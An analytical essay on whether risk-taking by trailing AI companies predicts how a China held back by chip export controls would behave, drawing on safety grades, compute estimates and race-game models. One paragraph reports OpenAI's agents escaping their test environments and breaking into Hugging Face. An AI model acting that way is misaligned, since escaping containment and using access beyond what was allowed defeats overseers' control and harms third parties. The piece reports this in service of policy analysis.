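# Does the behavior of trailing AI companies predict how a trailing state would act?

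## The inference from trailing companies to a trailing state

The United States and China are home to nearly all the companies that build the most capable AI systems, and the American companies are ahead. Since October 2022, US export controls have restricted the sale to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. A large part of the controls' purpose is to keep China behind. Training and running a large AI model takes an enormous amount of computing power (compute), so a country with fewer good chips should, other things being equal, build weaker models or build them later.

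Some people worry that the controls could make China more dangerous, and they point to American AI companies as evidence. Some companies that fell behind their rivals seem to have then built or released systems with less testing or fewer safeguards to gain time. Falling behind might affect a state in the same way, in which case the controls would make Chinese AI development both slower and more reckless.

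Laid out in steps, the argument goes like this. (The frontier is the most capable AI that exists at a given time, and a trailing actor is a company or state whose best systems are less capable than the leader's.)

1. US AI companies that trailed the frontier took more risk.
2. Being behind caused them to take it.
3. The same cause would act on a state that is behind.
4. So a China that export controls keep behind would take more risk than a China that had caught up.

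The companies' record leaves the claims about them open to dispute, but this section accepts those claims for the sake of argument and tests premise 3, the inference from companies to states. Even if competition made a chatbot company careless, the argument must still show that it would have the same effect on a government with an army, a treasury and 1.4 billion people.

Some participants in the chip debate start from nearly the opposite premise. *2028* (2026), a policy paper by Anthropic, one of the leading US labs, argues that the danger lies in a close race. If Chinese labs are level with American ones or just behind, it says, firms in both countries will feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments will hesitate to regulate. Anthropic therefore wants tighter controls, which it thinks could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. It also competes with the Chinese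 labs and would gain from such a lead. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took a similar line in May 2026, saying that the two countries could set up a protocol on AI safety only because the United States was in front, as Axios reported in *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China*. Mathematical models of races bear on which view is right, but they do not all agree.

### What the companies did

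Google is the best-known case. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Google opened its own chatbot, Bard, to the public four months later. Bloomberg reported in April 2023 that some employees who had tested Bard had asked the company not to launch it. Elon Musk's company xAI scored 1.23 in July 2025 in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), in which a panel of outside experts grades AI companies on their safety practices and an A is worth 4. A year later, it scored 0.65, an F, in the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), and the reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) reports that by July 2026 Meta had entirely dropped its pledge to pause development on its own if its systems came near certain danger thresholds. But Google DeepMind had dropped its pledge too, and Anthropic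 loosened its rules while holding the top grade in the index. Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy for developing stronger models promised a unilateral pause once a model crossed certain thresholds, but under the newest version the company will only consider a pause if its competitors do the same.

The July 2026 round gives some support to the claim that trailing companies took more risk. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+ and xAI an F, so the two trailing companies have the two lowest American grades. But Meta's score rose from 1.06 to 1.32 over the year, even though it trailed throughout. The grades also measure documentation as much as conduct. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) pointed out that the reviewers relied largely on published policies, research and disclosures, that xAI did not answer the institute's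 survey, and that the panel includes several people who are already very worried about advanced AI.

OpenAI, a leading AI company, had serious safety incidents despite a good grade. The Future of Life Institute ranked it first for risk assessment on evidence up to 3 June 2026. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) describes how, that same summer, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped their test environments and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI has since notified more than 100 organizations of misbehavior by its agents.

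The claim that being behind caused the risk-taking is weaker still. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Krishan that the top three might do well on safety because they are American, or "because they're the richest companies who've been at this the longest", and declined to guess which. An old, rich company could easily be both ahead and careful without its lead causing the care. When leading companies weaken their own pledges and cite their rivals as the reason, it looks like an effect of competition in general, which affects leaders as well as trailing companies. These points don't refute the claims about companies, but granting those claims means accepting more than the evidence shows.

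### How far behind China is, and in what

*Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (Chan, 2026), testimony to a US House committee, describes a first round of US export controls under the first Trump administration. These barred Huawei, now China's leading designer of AI chips, from having its chips made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, and stopped the Dutch firm ASML from selling China its most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits on chips. The Biden administration restricted exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools in October 2022 and again in 2023. Before 2023, the US company Nvidia had at least 90% of the Chinese market for AI chips. By 2025, Chinese makers had nearly 41% of it. Chan thinks the controls spurred China's domestic chipmaking even as they slowed Chinese AI in the near term.

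Domestic production is still tiny compared with Nvidia's. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much less powerful, so the group converts both totals into the number of Nvidia H100s, a chip first shipped in 2022, that would provide the same rated performance. Huawei's output is equivalent to 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's to 23 million. Huawei's total is therefore less than 4% of Nvidia's, and only 6% even at the extremes of the group's uncertainty. The tightest constraint for now is high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to the processor. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese-made memory alone, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

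Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used satellite images to study Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia. They counted the cooling units on and around the buildings, calculated how much heat those units could remove and therefore how much power the computers could draw, and inferred from Huawei's sales record which chips the site uses. Their November 2026 estimate is 81,000 H100-equivalents in operation, with a 90% interval from 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data center in the world. They found only two other Chinese sites that are likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

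Neither figure measures the gap between the two countries. Huawei supplied only about a fifth of China's AI chips in 2025, according to the market shares Chan cites, and much of the rest came from abroad. Nvidia sells worldwide, while Google and Amazon make their own chips. Parrack puts the American advantage in national totals at about 9 to 1, and the writer Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, puts it at roughly 7 to 1.

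The models are much closer than that. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI modeled the chance that model i solves task j as σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where θᵢ is the model's ability, δⱼ is the task's difficulty, and σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. Fitting this to the results puts all the models on one scale, on which every 200 points triple the odds of solving a given task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the best model in the comparison, scored 1260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about twelve times as high. CAISI estimated the lag by finding an earlier American model of similar ability, GPT-5, which was released about eight months before DeepSeek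 V4 Pro.

DeepSeek's own test results imply a lag of only about two months. Much of the difference from CAISI's estimate comes from the choice of tests. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions, DeepSeek's model scored 90% and GPT-5.5 scored 96%, but on an unpublished software test that CAISI built, they scored 44% and 78%. CAISI belongs to a government with a stake in the answer, though it committed to its tests before seeing any results. In November 2026, Wang gave an estimate similar to CAISI's, six to nine months.

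China is less than a year behind in models with perhaps a seventh or a ninth of the compute, partly because a lab does not need a whole country's chips to train one model. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab has only about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart. Extra chips speed up research less than proportionally, so that advantage makes research roughly 1.9 times as fast. Many Chinese models also save computation by activating only a small part of the network for each piece of text. According to Chan, Chinese labs have probably also relied on smuggled chips, chips in data centers abroad, and distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one to copy part of its ability.

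A shortage of chips limits the quantity of AI more directly than its quality. The number of chips determines how many experiments a lab can run at once and how many copies of a finished model a country can run. Even if Chinese and American models were equally good tomorrow, the United States could still deploy about nine times as much AI as China. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (May 2025) made this point while predicting that Chinese models would probably match American ones within the year. That prediction was wrong by the Commerce Department's measurements, but the distinction between quantity and quality still holds.

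The trailing American companies were behind in models but had plenty of chips. xAI built Colossus 2. Meta is one of four companies that planned to spend a combined $650 billion in 2026, by Chan's account, when Alibaba's plan was $53 billion over three years. China is in nearly the opposite position, since its models are fairly near the frontier but it lacks chips and cannot simply buy them. Skipping a round of safety tests can save a company weeks, but it doesn't produce more chips. On the other hand, safety testing also uses compute, so a lab that is short of chips has a reason to skimp on it that xAI and Meta did not have. Either way, "being behind" may refer to two rather different conditions, and premise 3 depends on their being the same.

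The size of the gap can also change. Parekh's *AI* (2026), a newsletter post from late November 2026, describes Washington and the American labs acting that month against smuggled chips, chips rented abroad and distillation. If they succeed, the chip shortage should hold back Chinese models more than it does now. Looser export controls would ease the shortage. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, estimates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give the country more computing power than it could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

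### Three kinds of risk

The word "risk" in the argument can mean three different things, and the evidence from companies is good for only one of them.

Huawei plans to get around its lack of advanced lithography by stacking layers of circuitry, and its first AI chip to use the technique is due in 2030, according to Epoch AI. The plan is risky, but if it fails, Huawei loses money and time, and people elsewhere are no worse off.

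The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts the dangers of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks such as disruption of the labor market. Malfunctions include loss of control, in which a system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop it. Skimping on testing and safeguards mostly raises the risks of malicious use and malfunctions.

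A state can also provoke a conflict, for instance by blockading Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's best chips, or by sabotaging a rival's data centers.

What Google, Meta and xAI did is mainly evidence about the risk of harm from AI systems. Companies also gamble on projects, but that is not what worries people about a trailing China, and no AI company has been in a position to take military action such as blockading an island. Willingness to take one of these three kinds of risk also need not imply willingness to take the others. A government could spend billions on an untried chip design and still insist on careful testing of every model, or it could be cautious with its money and careless about what its labs release. So a general finding that trailing actors take more risks is of little use until we know which kinds of risk they took.

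### How much the companies should count

People who argue about premise 3 rarely hold that companies are a perfect guide to states or that they are no guide at all. They disagree about degree, and it helps to put a number on it. Let p be the probability, judging from companies alone, that falling behind makes an actor cut more corners. Let q be the probability that it does so to a particular state, judging from everything except the companies: how states behaved in earlier technology races, say, or how this one regulates its labs. The carry-over weight w, between 0 and 1, is how far the company evidence may shift the estimate for the state:

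estimate = w·p + (1 − w)·q

At w = 0 the companies count for nothing, and at w = 1 the state is just a very large company.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that p is 0.7 and q is 0.4. Someone who sets w at 0.1 gets 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.43 and still thinks the effect is slightly less likely than not. Someone who sets w at 0.8 gets 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.64. These two people accept the same facts about xAI and China, but they could well end up on opposite sides of the argument over chips.

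The formula can also be written as q + w·(p − q), so the weight matters more when p and q are further apart. Here they are 0.3 apart, so each extra tenth of w adds 0.03 to the estimate, which reaches one half when w is a third. If p were 0.5 and q were 0.45, w could change the estimate by at most 0.05, and its value would hardly be worth disputing.

There is no reason to expect w to be the same for every question. For the risk that a state provokes a conflict, it should be close to zero, since AI companies have no comparable record. For harm from AI systems, it could be much higher, and it may depend on who makes the decision. DeepSeek and Alibaba are also companies with rivals and investors, so what Meta did may be a fair guide to what they would do if the Chinese government didn't interfere, but it is a poorer guide to whether the government would interfere.

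## The view that any actor who falls behind takes more risk

People who see the behavior of trailing companies as strong evidence about trailing states think that an actor's position in a race explains more of its behavior than the kind of actor it is. A company and a state that are both losing a race they care about, and could both improve their chances by skipping safety work, have the same reason to skip it. If this view is right, what xAI did is evidence about how any actor in its position would behave, including a government.

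### States as firms

The best-known comparison of states with firms is in Kenneth Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979). The book founded structural realism, a school that explains what states do mainly by the distribution of power among them. Waltz wrote that states, "especially big ones, are like major corporations", and he defined the structure of international politics by its states, just as economists define a market by its firms. Tong (2024), in *State of nature versus states as firms*, points out that Waltz barely used Thomas Hobbes's comparison of states to people living without a government, although many readers attribute it to him.

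Economists assume that a firm wants profit, and Waltz assumes that a state wants to survive. Firms chasing profit create a market, which limits what each firm can do. States trying to survive likewise create an international system, which pushes each state toward some actions and away from others. Since the pressure comes from outside, states in similar positions should behave similarly even if one is a democracy and the other a dictatorship. If so, premise 3 would be easier to support, because one could predict how a trailing China would act without knowing much about Chinese politics.

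*International Politics Is Not Foreign Policy* (Waltz 1996) models international politics on oligopoly, a market shared by a few large firms, because great powers are also few and have the same sort of freedom. Outside pressure controls behavior less tightly in an oligopoly than under perfect competition. Under perfect competition, all firms face the same situation, and any firm that doesn't do what the situation requires goes out of business. If one firm improves its product, the rest copy it. An economist can predict what such firms will do without a theory of how any of them is run. The economists Edward Chamberlin and Joan Robinson showed in 1933 that behavior in an oligopoly is indeterminate. Large firms still feel pressure from competitors, but they can also manipulate the market and maneuver around each other, so economists can say useful things about them but "nothing for sure".

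That choice limits how much the analogy can support premise 3. The American AI industry is also an oligopoly, and its trailing members did not all behave alike. xAI's safety grade fell between 2025 and 2026, while Meta's rose. If two trailing companies in one country can act differently, a trailing great power's behavior is probably at least as hard to predict from its position.

Waltz also deliberately left out everything that happens inside a state. In a 1996 article, he answered the political scientist Colin Elman, who had asked whether theories like Waltz's could explain the foreign policy of particular states. Waltz said they could not, because his theory explains why states in similar positions act alike, while a theory of foreign policy has to explain why they act differently. He thought outside pressure accounts for a state's behavior only when it overrides the state's internal disposition,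 "which seldom happens". Elman had considered adding a few domestic variables to the theory. Waltz replied that a theory is not a collection of variables, and that nobody had worked out how to fit domestic politics into his. But he thought anyone predicting what a given state will do needs good judgment and a lot of information about that state. So Waltz, who drew the analogy, would not have set the carry-over weight anywhere near 1. Some critics would set it even lower because states, unlike companies, rarely cease to exist.

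The argument about chips also needs more than Waltz's theory, which gives a reason to think that position matters but doesn't imply that being behind makes anyone reckless. In the market mechanism he describes, everyone copies what works better. A trailing state might therefore copy the leader's methods, and whether that is dangerous depends on how careful the leader was. The claim that trailing actors take more risk requires another argument, which comes from mathematical models of races.

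### A race between two states

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, models two states racing to deploy a technology that would give one of them a decisive military or political advantage. A state that deploys the technology carelessly can cause a disaster that harms both, such as an unintended nuclear war.

In the game, each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3 and can see the other's level. At the end of each period, a state below level 3 has a fixed chance of moving up one level, so a state that starts behind may catch up or overtake the other.

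In each period, both states choose whether to deploy the technology and which version to deploy. A state can deploy any version up to its knowledge level. At level 2, it can choose between a powerful version at the limit of its understanding and a weaker version that it understands better. At level 1, it has only the weaker version, which is at the limit of its understanding.

The risk of disaster depends on how far the version a state deploys is below the limit of its knowledge. A state that deploys at its limit causes a disaster with probability δ₀, and one that deploys a step below its limit does so with a smaller probability, δ₁. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and cannot cause a disaster.

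An attempt can also fail harmlessly, and the race goes on. This happens with probability σ₁ for the weaker version and a lower probability, σ₂, for the stronger one. The chance that an attempt with the weaker version ends the race, by victory or disaster, is therefore 1 − σ₁, which Stafford and colleagues call low-tech performance. If both states deploy in the same period, the one with the stronger version gets the first chance to win. If the versions are equal, a coin toss decides who goes first.

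The winner's payoff is 0, the loser's is −e, and both states get −1 if there is a disaster. The enmity between the states, e, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a state loses if its rival wins, relative to what it loses in a disaster. If the United States were developing a new weapon, Russia might well sacrifice safety to build it first, but Britain would have little reason to, because it would lose little from an American victory.

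In this game, the weaker version carries the higher risk δ₀ when a state at level 1 deploys it, but only δ₁ when a state at level 2 does. A trailing state could therefore have the same power more safely if it caught up. Until then, it can either wait and probably lose, or deploy the weaker version without understanding it.

Whether a laggard cuts corners depends on how hostile the rivals are and how capable its technology is. If the rivals are highly hostile and the laggard is fairly capable, it cuts corners, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. If they are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is too weak to have much chance, it cuts corners only if it catches up, which raises the shared risk. Similarly, a runner who is slightly behind near the end of a race may be able to win only by taking a short cut, while runners who are level have something to lose by cheating and those far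 behind have given up.

One of the paper's propositions formalizes this by comparing the overall probability of disaster in a gap (one state at level 2, the other at level 1) with that in a tie (both at level 2). The comparison depends on enmity multiplied by low-tech performance, e(1 − σ₁).

| Value of e(1 − σ₁) | What the trailing state does | What two tied states do | Which is riskier |
|---|---|---|---|
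| At most 2δ₁ | Waits | Wait | Neither, since the risk is zero |
| Above 2δ₁ but no higher than τ | Waits | Deploy the weaker version | The tie |
| Above τ | Deploys at its limit | Deploy the weaker version | The gap |

The threshold τ lies between 2δ₁ and 1 − σ₂ − δ₀ + δ₁. Stafford and colleagues prove the result for cases where δ₁ is low, δ₀ is in an intermediate range, and the states learn either slowly enough or fast enough. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and numerical calculations suggest that the general pattern holds more widely. It also holds when disasters harm only the state that causes them, when there is a third knowledge level that is still risky, and when there are more than two racers. Where the game has several equilibria, the results describe the one with the least risk, so real rivals who fail to coordinate on it could face more risk.

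The model supports the argument about chips only in the bottom row of the table. In the middle row, holding China back makes everyone safer. Which row applies depends partly on whether AI that is some months old could still decide the contest. Stafford and colleagues write about knowledge, but they expect hardware, engineers and data to matter in a similar way. A shortage of chips limits how many copies of an AI model a country can run, so it probably lowers China's low-tech performance, which makes a gamble less attractive. But the controls could also make China more hostile, and in the paper's model, higher enmity never reduces the risk of disaster.

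The paper warns against using its model as a general argument for widening or narrowing gaps between great powers. It suggests that it might be better to reduce enmity, or to use rewards and penalties to keep both sides from deploying the technology. In the paper's game, a state can win at any time, even from behind. A race that ends only when one side gets far enough ahead would work differently, and the paper predicts that corner-cutting in such a race would be worst around the point where the laggard is about to give up.

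Stafford and colleagues evidently think that similar dynamics affect companies as well as states, because they cite Meta as a recent example. They write that the company knowingly used algorithms on Facebook that promoted content likely to make people angry, in order to protect its declining market share. The example fits their main result only loosely. Meta was a huge incumbent losing ground, and the case doesn't show whether it would have been more careful if it had been level with a rival. It does illustrate the broader point that competition leads to risks that fall partly on other people.

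The economics paper *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-maximizing AI firms and adds in a footnote that the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. Such models can easily describe states instead of firms because their equations contain no voters, shareholders or ministries. The view is appealing because it gives reasons for gambling that don't depend on what kind of actor is doing it. But the values in the equations may still differ between a company and a state.

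### When gambling pays

A one-shot simplification shows which numbers matter. It is not Stafford and colleagues' own model, but it borrows their terms. A trailing actor chooses once between gambling and waiting. Let

- e be the loss if the rival wins, with a shared disaster counted as 1,
- s be the chance of catching up by other means, which remains open after a failed gamble,
- σ be the chance that the gamble fails harmlessly,
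- δ be the chance that it causes a disaster, and
- L be the share of the disaster that the decision-maker feels.

An actor that waits expects to lose (1 − s)·e, since the rival wins unless the actor catches up. An actor that gambles loses δ·L on average from disaster. If the gamble fails harmlessly, it is back where it started, which adds an expected loss of σ·(1 − s)·e. If the gamble succeeds, it loses nothing. Gambling is therefore better when

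(1 − s)·e·(1 − σ) > δ·L

The left side is the expected defeat that the gamble removes, and the right side is the disaster the decision-maker expects to suffer.

Suppose e = 0.3, σ = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and L = 1, and the actor has no other way to catch up (s = 0). The left side is 0.15 and the right side is 0.1, so the actor gambles. If it has an even chance of catching up by other means (s = 0.5), the left side falls to 0.075, and it waits. If the decision-maker also feels only half of the harm from a disaster (L = 0.5), the right side falls to 0.05, and the actor gambles again. The actor switches from gambling to waiting once s passes one third if L = 1, or two thirds if L = 0.5.

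In these examples, the actor's decision changes twice even though it is just as far behind each time, its rival's victory would be just as bad, and the technology is just as dangerous. Anyone who accepts the inequality but thinks that companies tell us little about states has to show that some of the numbers in it differ between the two, because similar numbers lead to similar behavior. A state may have more ways to catch up than a company does, or its rulers may feel more or less of a disaster than a chief executive would.

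One of the thresholds in the table also follows from the inequality. If two tied states both wait, each has an even chance of winning, so s is one half. A tied state that deploys the weaker version runs the lower risk δ₁ and, in this model, bears all of the harm from a disaster. With these values, the inequality becomes e(1 − σ₁) > 2δ₁, which is the table's threshold for tied states to begin deploying.

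A trailing state has a smaller s than a tied state, which makes gambling more attractive. But the only version it can deploy is at the limit of its knowledge, so it faces δ₀ instead of δ₁, which makes gambling less attractive. The model has two halves because falling behind has these opposing effects.

The size of the two effects can be worked out from the disaster risks in one of Stafford and colleagues' charts, which are 11% at the limit and 1% a step below it. If an attempt with the weaker version decides the race 13% of the time, tied states deploy once enmity (e) exceeds about 0.15, while a laggard with no other way to catch up deploys only above about 0.85. Between those values, the laggard is the more cautious party. Above 0.85, it is far more dangerous, because each of its attempts has an 11% chance of disaster and only a 2% chance of victory. It accepts those odds because, at that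 level of enmity, it regards defeat as nearly as bad as catastrophe. People who expect a trailing China to gamble with a shared catastrophe should therefore believe either that its leaders see an American victory as nearly that bad, or that they would not feel much of the disaster.

The simplification leaves out what the leader does. With e at 0.3 and σ₁ at 0.5, as in the first example, the full model has an equilibrium in which the laggard stops gambling once δ₀ exceeds about 17%, compared with 15% under the simplified inequality with s = 0. The thresholds differ partly because waiting does not protect the laggard from a disaster that the leader causes.

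Stafford and colleagues emphasize that, in the example with the 17% threshold, making the technology slightly safer can raise the overall risk. If δ₀ falls from 18% to 16%, the laggard may start to deploy it. Sharing safety research with a rival could therefore backfire when the improvement is small and the rival was holding back. This is less of a worry at high enmity, since the laggard may already be deploying the technology despite the risk.

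### What people do when they are behind

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied how people behave in a race, rather than modelling what a calculating actor would do. They recruited participants online, matched them in pairs and told each to act as a company developing a technology. In every round, each player chose Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and also earned them more in that round whatever the rival did. A game lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone further by the end won a prize of 100 points, which the two split if they were level.

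Unsafe choices carried a private risk. A player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the task. The probability of a setback rose with the share of rounds the player had played Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

Neither of the researchers' two main preregistered predictions came true. Players facing a maximum risk of 90% chose Unsafe about as often as those facing 60%, and players' scores on a separate test of risk appetite did not predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. Most clearly, players copied their rivals. In the fullest analysis, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just done so.

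Position mattered too, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the paper's title suggests. Among players in pairs where both had just chosen Safe, each step of lead was associated with about a quarter lower odds of choosing Unsafe. That result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and not significant in a version of the analysis that left out the player's first move (p = 0.113). The pattern also depended on what the player had just done. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a rival who chose Safe, the estimates imply that those who were behind chose Unsafe slightly less often. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading any of these associations as cause and effect, because each choice in a repeated game depends on everything that came before it.

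The experiment gives mild support to the view that an actor's position matters more than what kind of actor it is. Differences in players' taste for risk explained little, and what happened in the race explained more. But the players were individuals, so the experiment can't show that companies and governments respond alike. A setback also harmed only the player who suffered it, whereas a failure of AI safety could harm many other people. The most reliable effect, copying a rival's recklessness, would also apply to an actor in the lead. If Chinese labs respond more to what American labs do than to how far ahead those labs are, the leaders' conduct matters more than the size of the gap.

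### Whether a close race is worse

In its May 2026 policy paper, Anthropic agrees that competition affects companies and governments in much the same way, but it thinks the danger comes from a close race, in which labs rush their releases and governments hesitate to regulate.

The company says a wide American lead would relieve both pressures. It hopes American labs will make a large advance in 2028 and China will have nothing similar until 2029 or 2030, which would give democracies time to write rules. It also thinks talks with China about AI safety would go better from a position of strength.

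Anthropic's argument puts the United States and China in the table's middle row, where a tie is riskier than a gap. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) independently supports the idea that close races are dangerous. It models states that may or may not know how capable their rivals are. In the model, states that find out they are close cut back sharply on safety, while those that find out they are far apart compete less. Races are also usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely. Robert Trager co-wrote both this paper and the one in which a frustrated laggard gambles, and the two results describe different conditions.

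Anthropic says much less about what a state 12 to 24 months behind would do. Its description of the stakes suggests that losing would be very bad for such a state. It expects AI to alter the balance of power among nations, and it argues that a compute advantage compounds into a durable lead. A Chinese leader who believed this would assign a high value to e and a low one to s, and both favor a gamble. The paper also calls this a possibly once-in-a-generation opportunity for the United States to secure its lead, which would not reassure a Chinese leader.

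But a durable enough lead would also make Chinese AI less likely to be decisive, so taking risks with it would be pointless. The argument for a wide gap therefore works best if the gap is very wide. A lead of a year or two might be enough, or it might leave China as the capable but frustrated laggard. Anthropic also expects a continuing contest rather than a race with a finish line. If that is correct, a country behind in 2028 can still recover later, which raises s and makes waiting more attractive.

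The American labs are also close to one another. Even if China were two years behind, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic would still be under pressure from one another to release early. A lead over China would give them time, but they would still have to use it for safety. There is some sign that they want to. Fudenberg and Koh note that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research could catch up, and that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon expressed support. Under its own rules, however, Anthropic commits only to consider a pause if its competitors pause too.

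Fudenberg and Koh's model is directly relevant to whether a leader would slow down. Two firms each choose how fast to develop, from a complete pause to a maximum speed of 1, while safety research advances at a fixed speed g, which is less than 1. Whenever the more capable firm is ahead of what safety research can handle, a disaster could end both firms' profits, and the risk stays the same or rises as the gap grows. Each firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate a, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate b.

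The outcome depends on how dangerous it is for both firms to race forever, summarized as a constant rate of disaster, h. If h is below (1 − g)(a − b), the firms race, and no equilibrium in which they respond only to the current state of the race has them permanently hold back together. If h is above (1 − g)a, always racing is no longer an equilibrium, but a strategy of restraint is. Between those values, both are possible, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. For example, with a = 2, b = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

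Under the strategy of restraint, the trailing firm always develops at full speed. In this model, its speed does no direct harm while it remains behind, because the danger comes only from the most capable system in existence. The firm's behavior therefore doesn't show that falling behind leads to more risk. The leader determines the level of risk. It may race for a while and then pause until safety research or its rival catches up. Once the two firms are level and safe, they advance together at the speed of safety research.

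Anthropic recommends that the leader protect its lead, while in Fudenberg and Koh's model the leader lets the gap close as part of a stable arrangement for restraint. If the leader insists on staying ahead of a rival that is developing at full speed, it cannot pause for long. The model is about profits, though, and an American government might accept a great deal of risk before it let the Chinese military draw level.

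The two models of laggards also disagree about whether AI that is not the best in the world can cause a catastrophe. In Stafford and colleagues' model, a trailing state can cause one with inferior technology that it does not understand, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's model only frontier AI is dangerous. If Fudenberg and Koh are right, a reckless China eight months behind adds little risk until it catches up. But if systems well short of the frontier are already dangerous enough, as they may be when someone uses them to attack computer networks or build weapons, then a trailing state's behavior matters a good deal, and so does whether it resembles a trailing company's.

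Besides tighter chip controls, Anthropic's paper asks the US government to punish Chinese labs for distilling American models and to promote American AI abroad, and all of these would probably help the company's sales. In testimony to the US Senate on Anthropic's behalf, Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor in whether China closes the gap. He also said that Anthropic refuses to serve companies anywhere in the world that are majority-owned from restricted regions such as China, a policy that must lose it some customers. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, a newsletter post about the May paper, compares the company's confidence to religious faith and accuses it of ignoring contrary evidence.

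Anthropic has an interest in claiming that close races are dangerous, but the claim may still be true and doesn't depend on the company's word. Its evidence about China is less useful here. It cites figures showing weak safety practices at Chinese labs, but those labs were both behind American ones and close to them. Their conduct could result from trailing or from a tight race, or it could have little to do with either.

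## The view that a state which falls behind is not like a company

People who think companies are a poor guide to states would set the carry-over weight, w, close to zero. They then have to rely on other evidence, and some expect a trailing state to be calmer than a trailing company while others expect it to be bolder. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that the company evidence alone puts the probability of corner-cutting at 0.7 and that w is 0.1. Someone whose other evidence points to 0.2 would estimate 0.25, while someone whose other evidence points to 0.9 would estimate 0.88.

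### A state with other plans

In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, an essay from November 2025, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, mainly argued that American safety laws would reduce the country's lead only slightly. He estimated that they would add 1 or 2% to the cost of training a model, at a time when the United States had ten times China's compute. He also described a fairly calm China, which he thought was not trying to build the best models.

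Alexander divides the competition into compute, models and applications. The United States leads in compute and therefore in models. China is most likely to win in applications, because it is better at advanced manufacturing and its government can override complaints about lost jobs or intellectual property. In his account, China plans to catch up in chip production, which it expects to take ten years. Until then it will accept models that are a year or two behind, and use smuggled chips and stolen techniques to keep the gap from growing to four or five years. It will meanwhile build its models into robots, drones and missile-targeting systems, hoping to gain more from them than Americans gain from better models used mostly to answer questions.

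This would make China a fast follower, which lets others reach a capability first and then copies it cheaply. A fast follower has little reason to gamble, because it has other ways to catch up and can lose the race in models without losing the larger contest.

The plan makes sense only if a lead of a year or two is not decisive. Alexander infers that the Chinese don't really believe in superintelligence (AI that far exceeds people at nearly everything) or recursive self-improvement (AI systems building better AI systems). If they did, he argues, they would not be so relaxed about an American lead. He notes one exception, DeepSeek's chief executive Liang Wenfeng, but thinks companies have less influence over the government in China than in the United States. DeepSeek is also too poor to build enormous data centers without the state's help.

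The blogger Rohit Krishnan accepted most of these points in *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, but he thought the essay relied too heavily on Chinese disbelief. What Chinese officials say does not always match what they are working on, and a believer already runs one of the country's top labs. The Communist Party also has a long record of quickly moving too much capital into whatever it sees as a strategic opportunity. Krishnan therefore called the disbelief an "unstable parameter". A breakthrough at an American lab would probably not stay secret for years, and Beijing could then change its mind.

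Alexander answered in the comments that China was not behaving like a country that expected superintelligence soon. It gave AI computing less state support than he would expect, and it was rumored to be forcing its labs to use Chinese chips even when better Western ones were available. He wrote that China was so far behind in chips that it could either follow the leaders quickly or panic, and it didn't look panicked. Krishnan replied that it was enough for some of the people building the models to believe in superintelligence. He took the push for domestic chips as a sign that the Communist Party will accept short-term losses for a long-term gain.

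Alexander and Krishnan disagree mostly because they are considering different times. Alexander describes China as it was in late 2025, while Krishnan asks what it would do after a shock. Krishnan's question matters more for the argument about export controls, because that argument concerns a China that knows it has been kept behind for years. If following fast and panicking are the only choices, China may stay calm only as long as its leaders think they have time.

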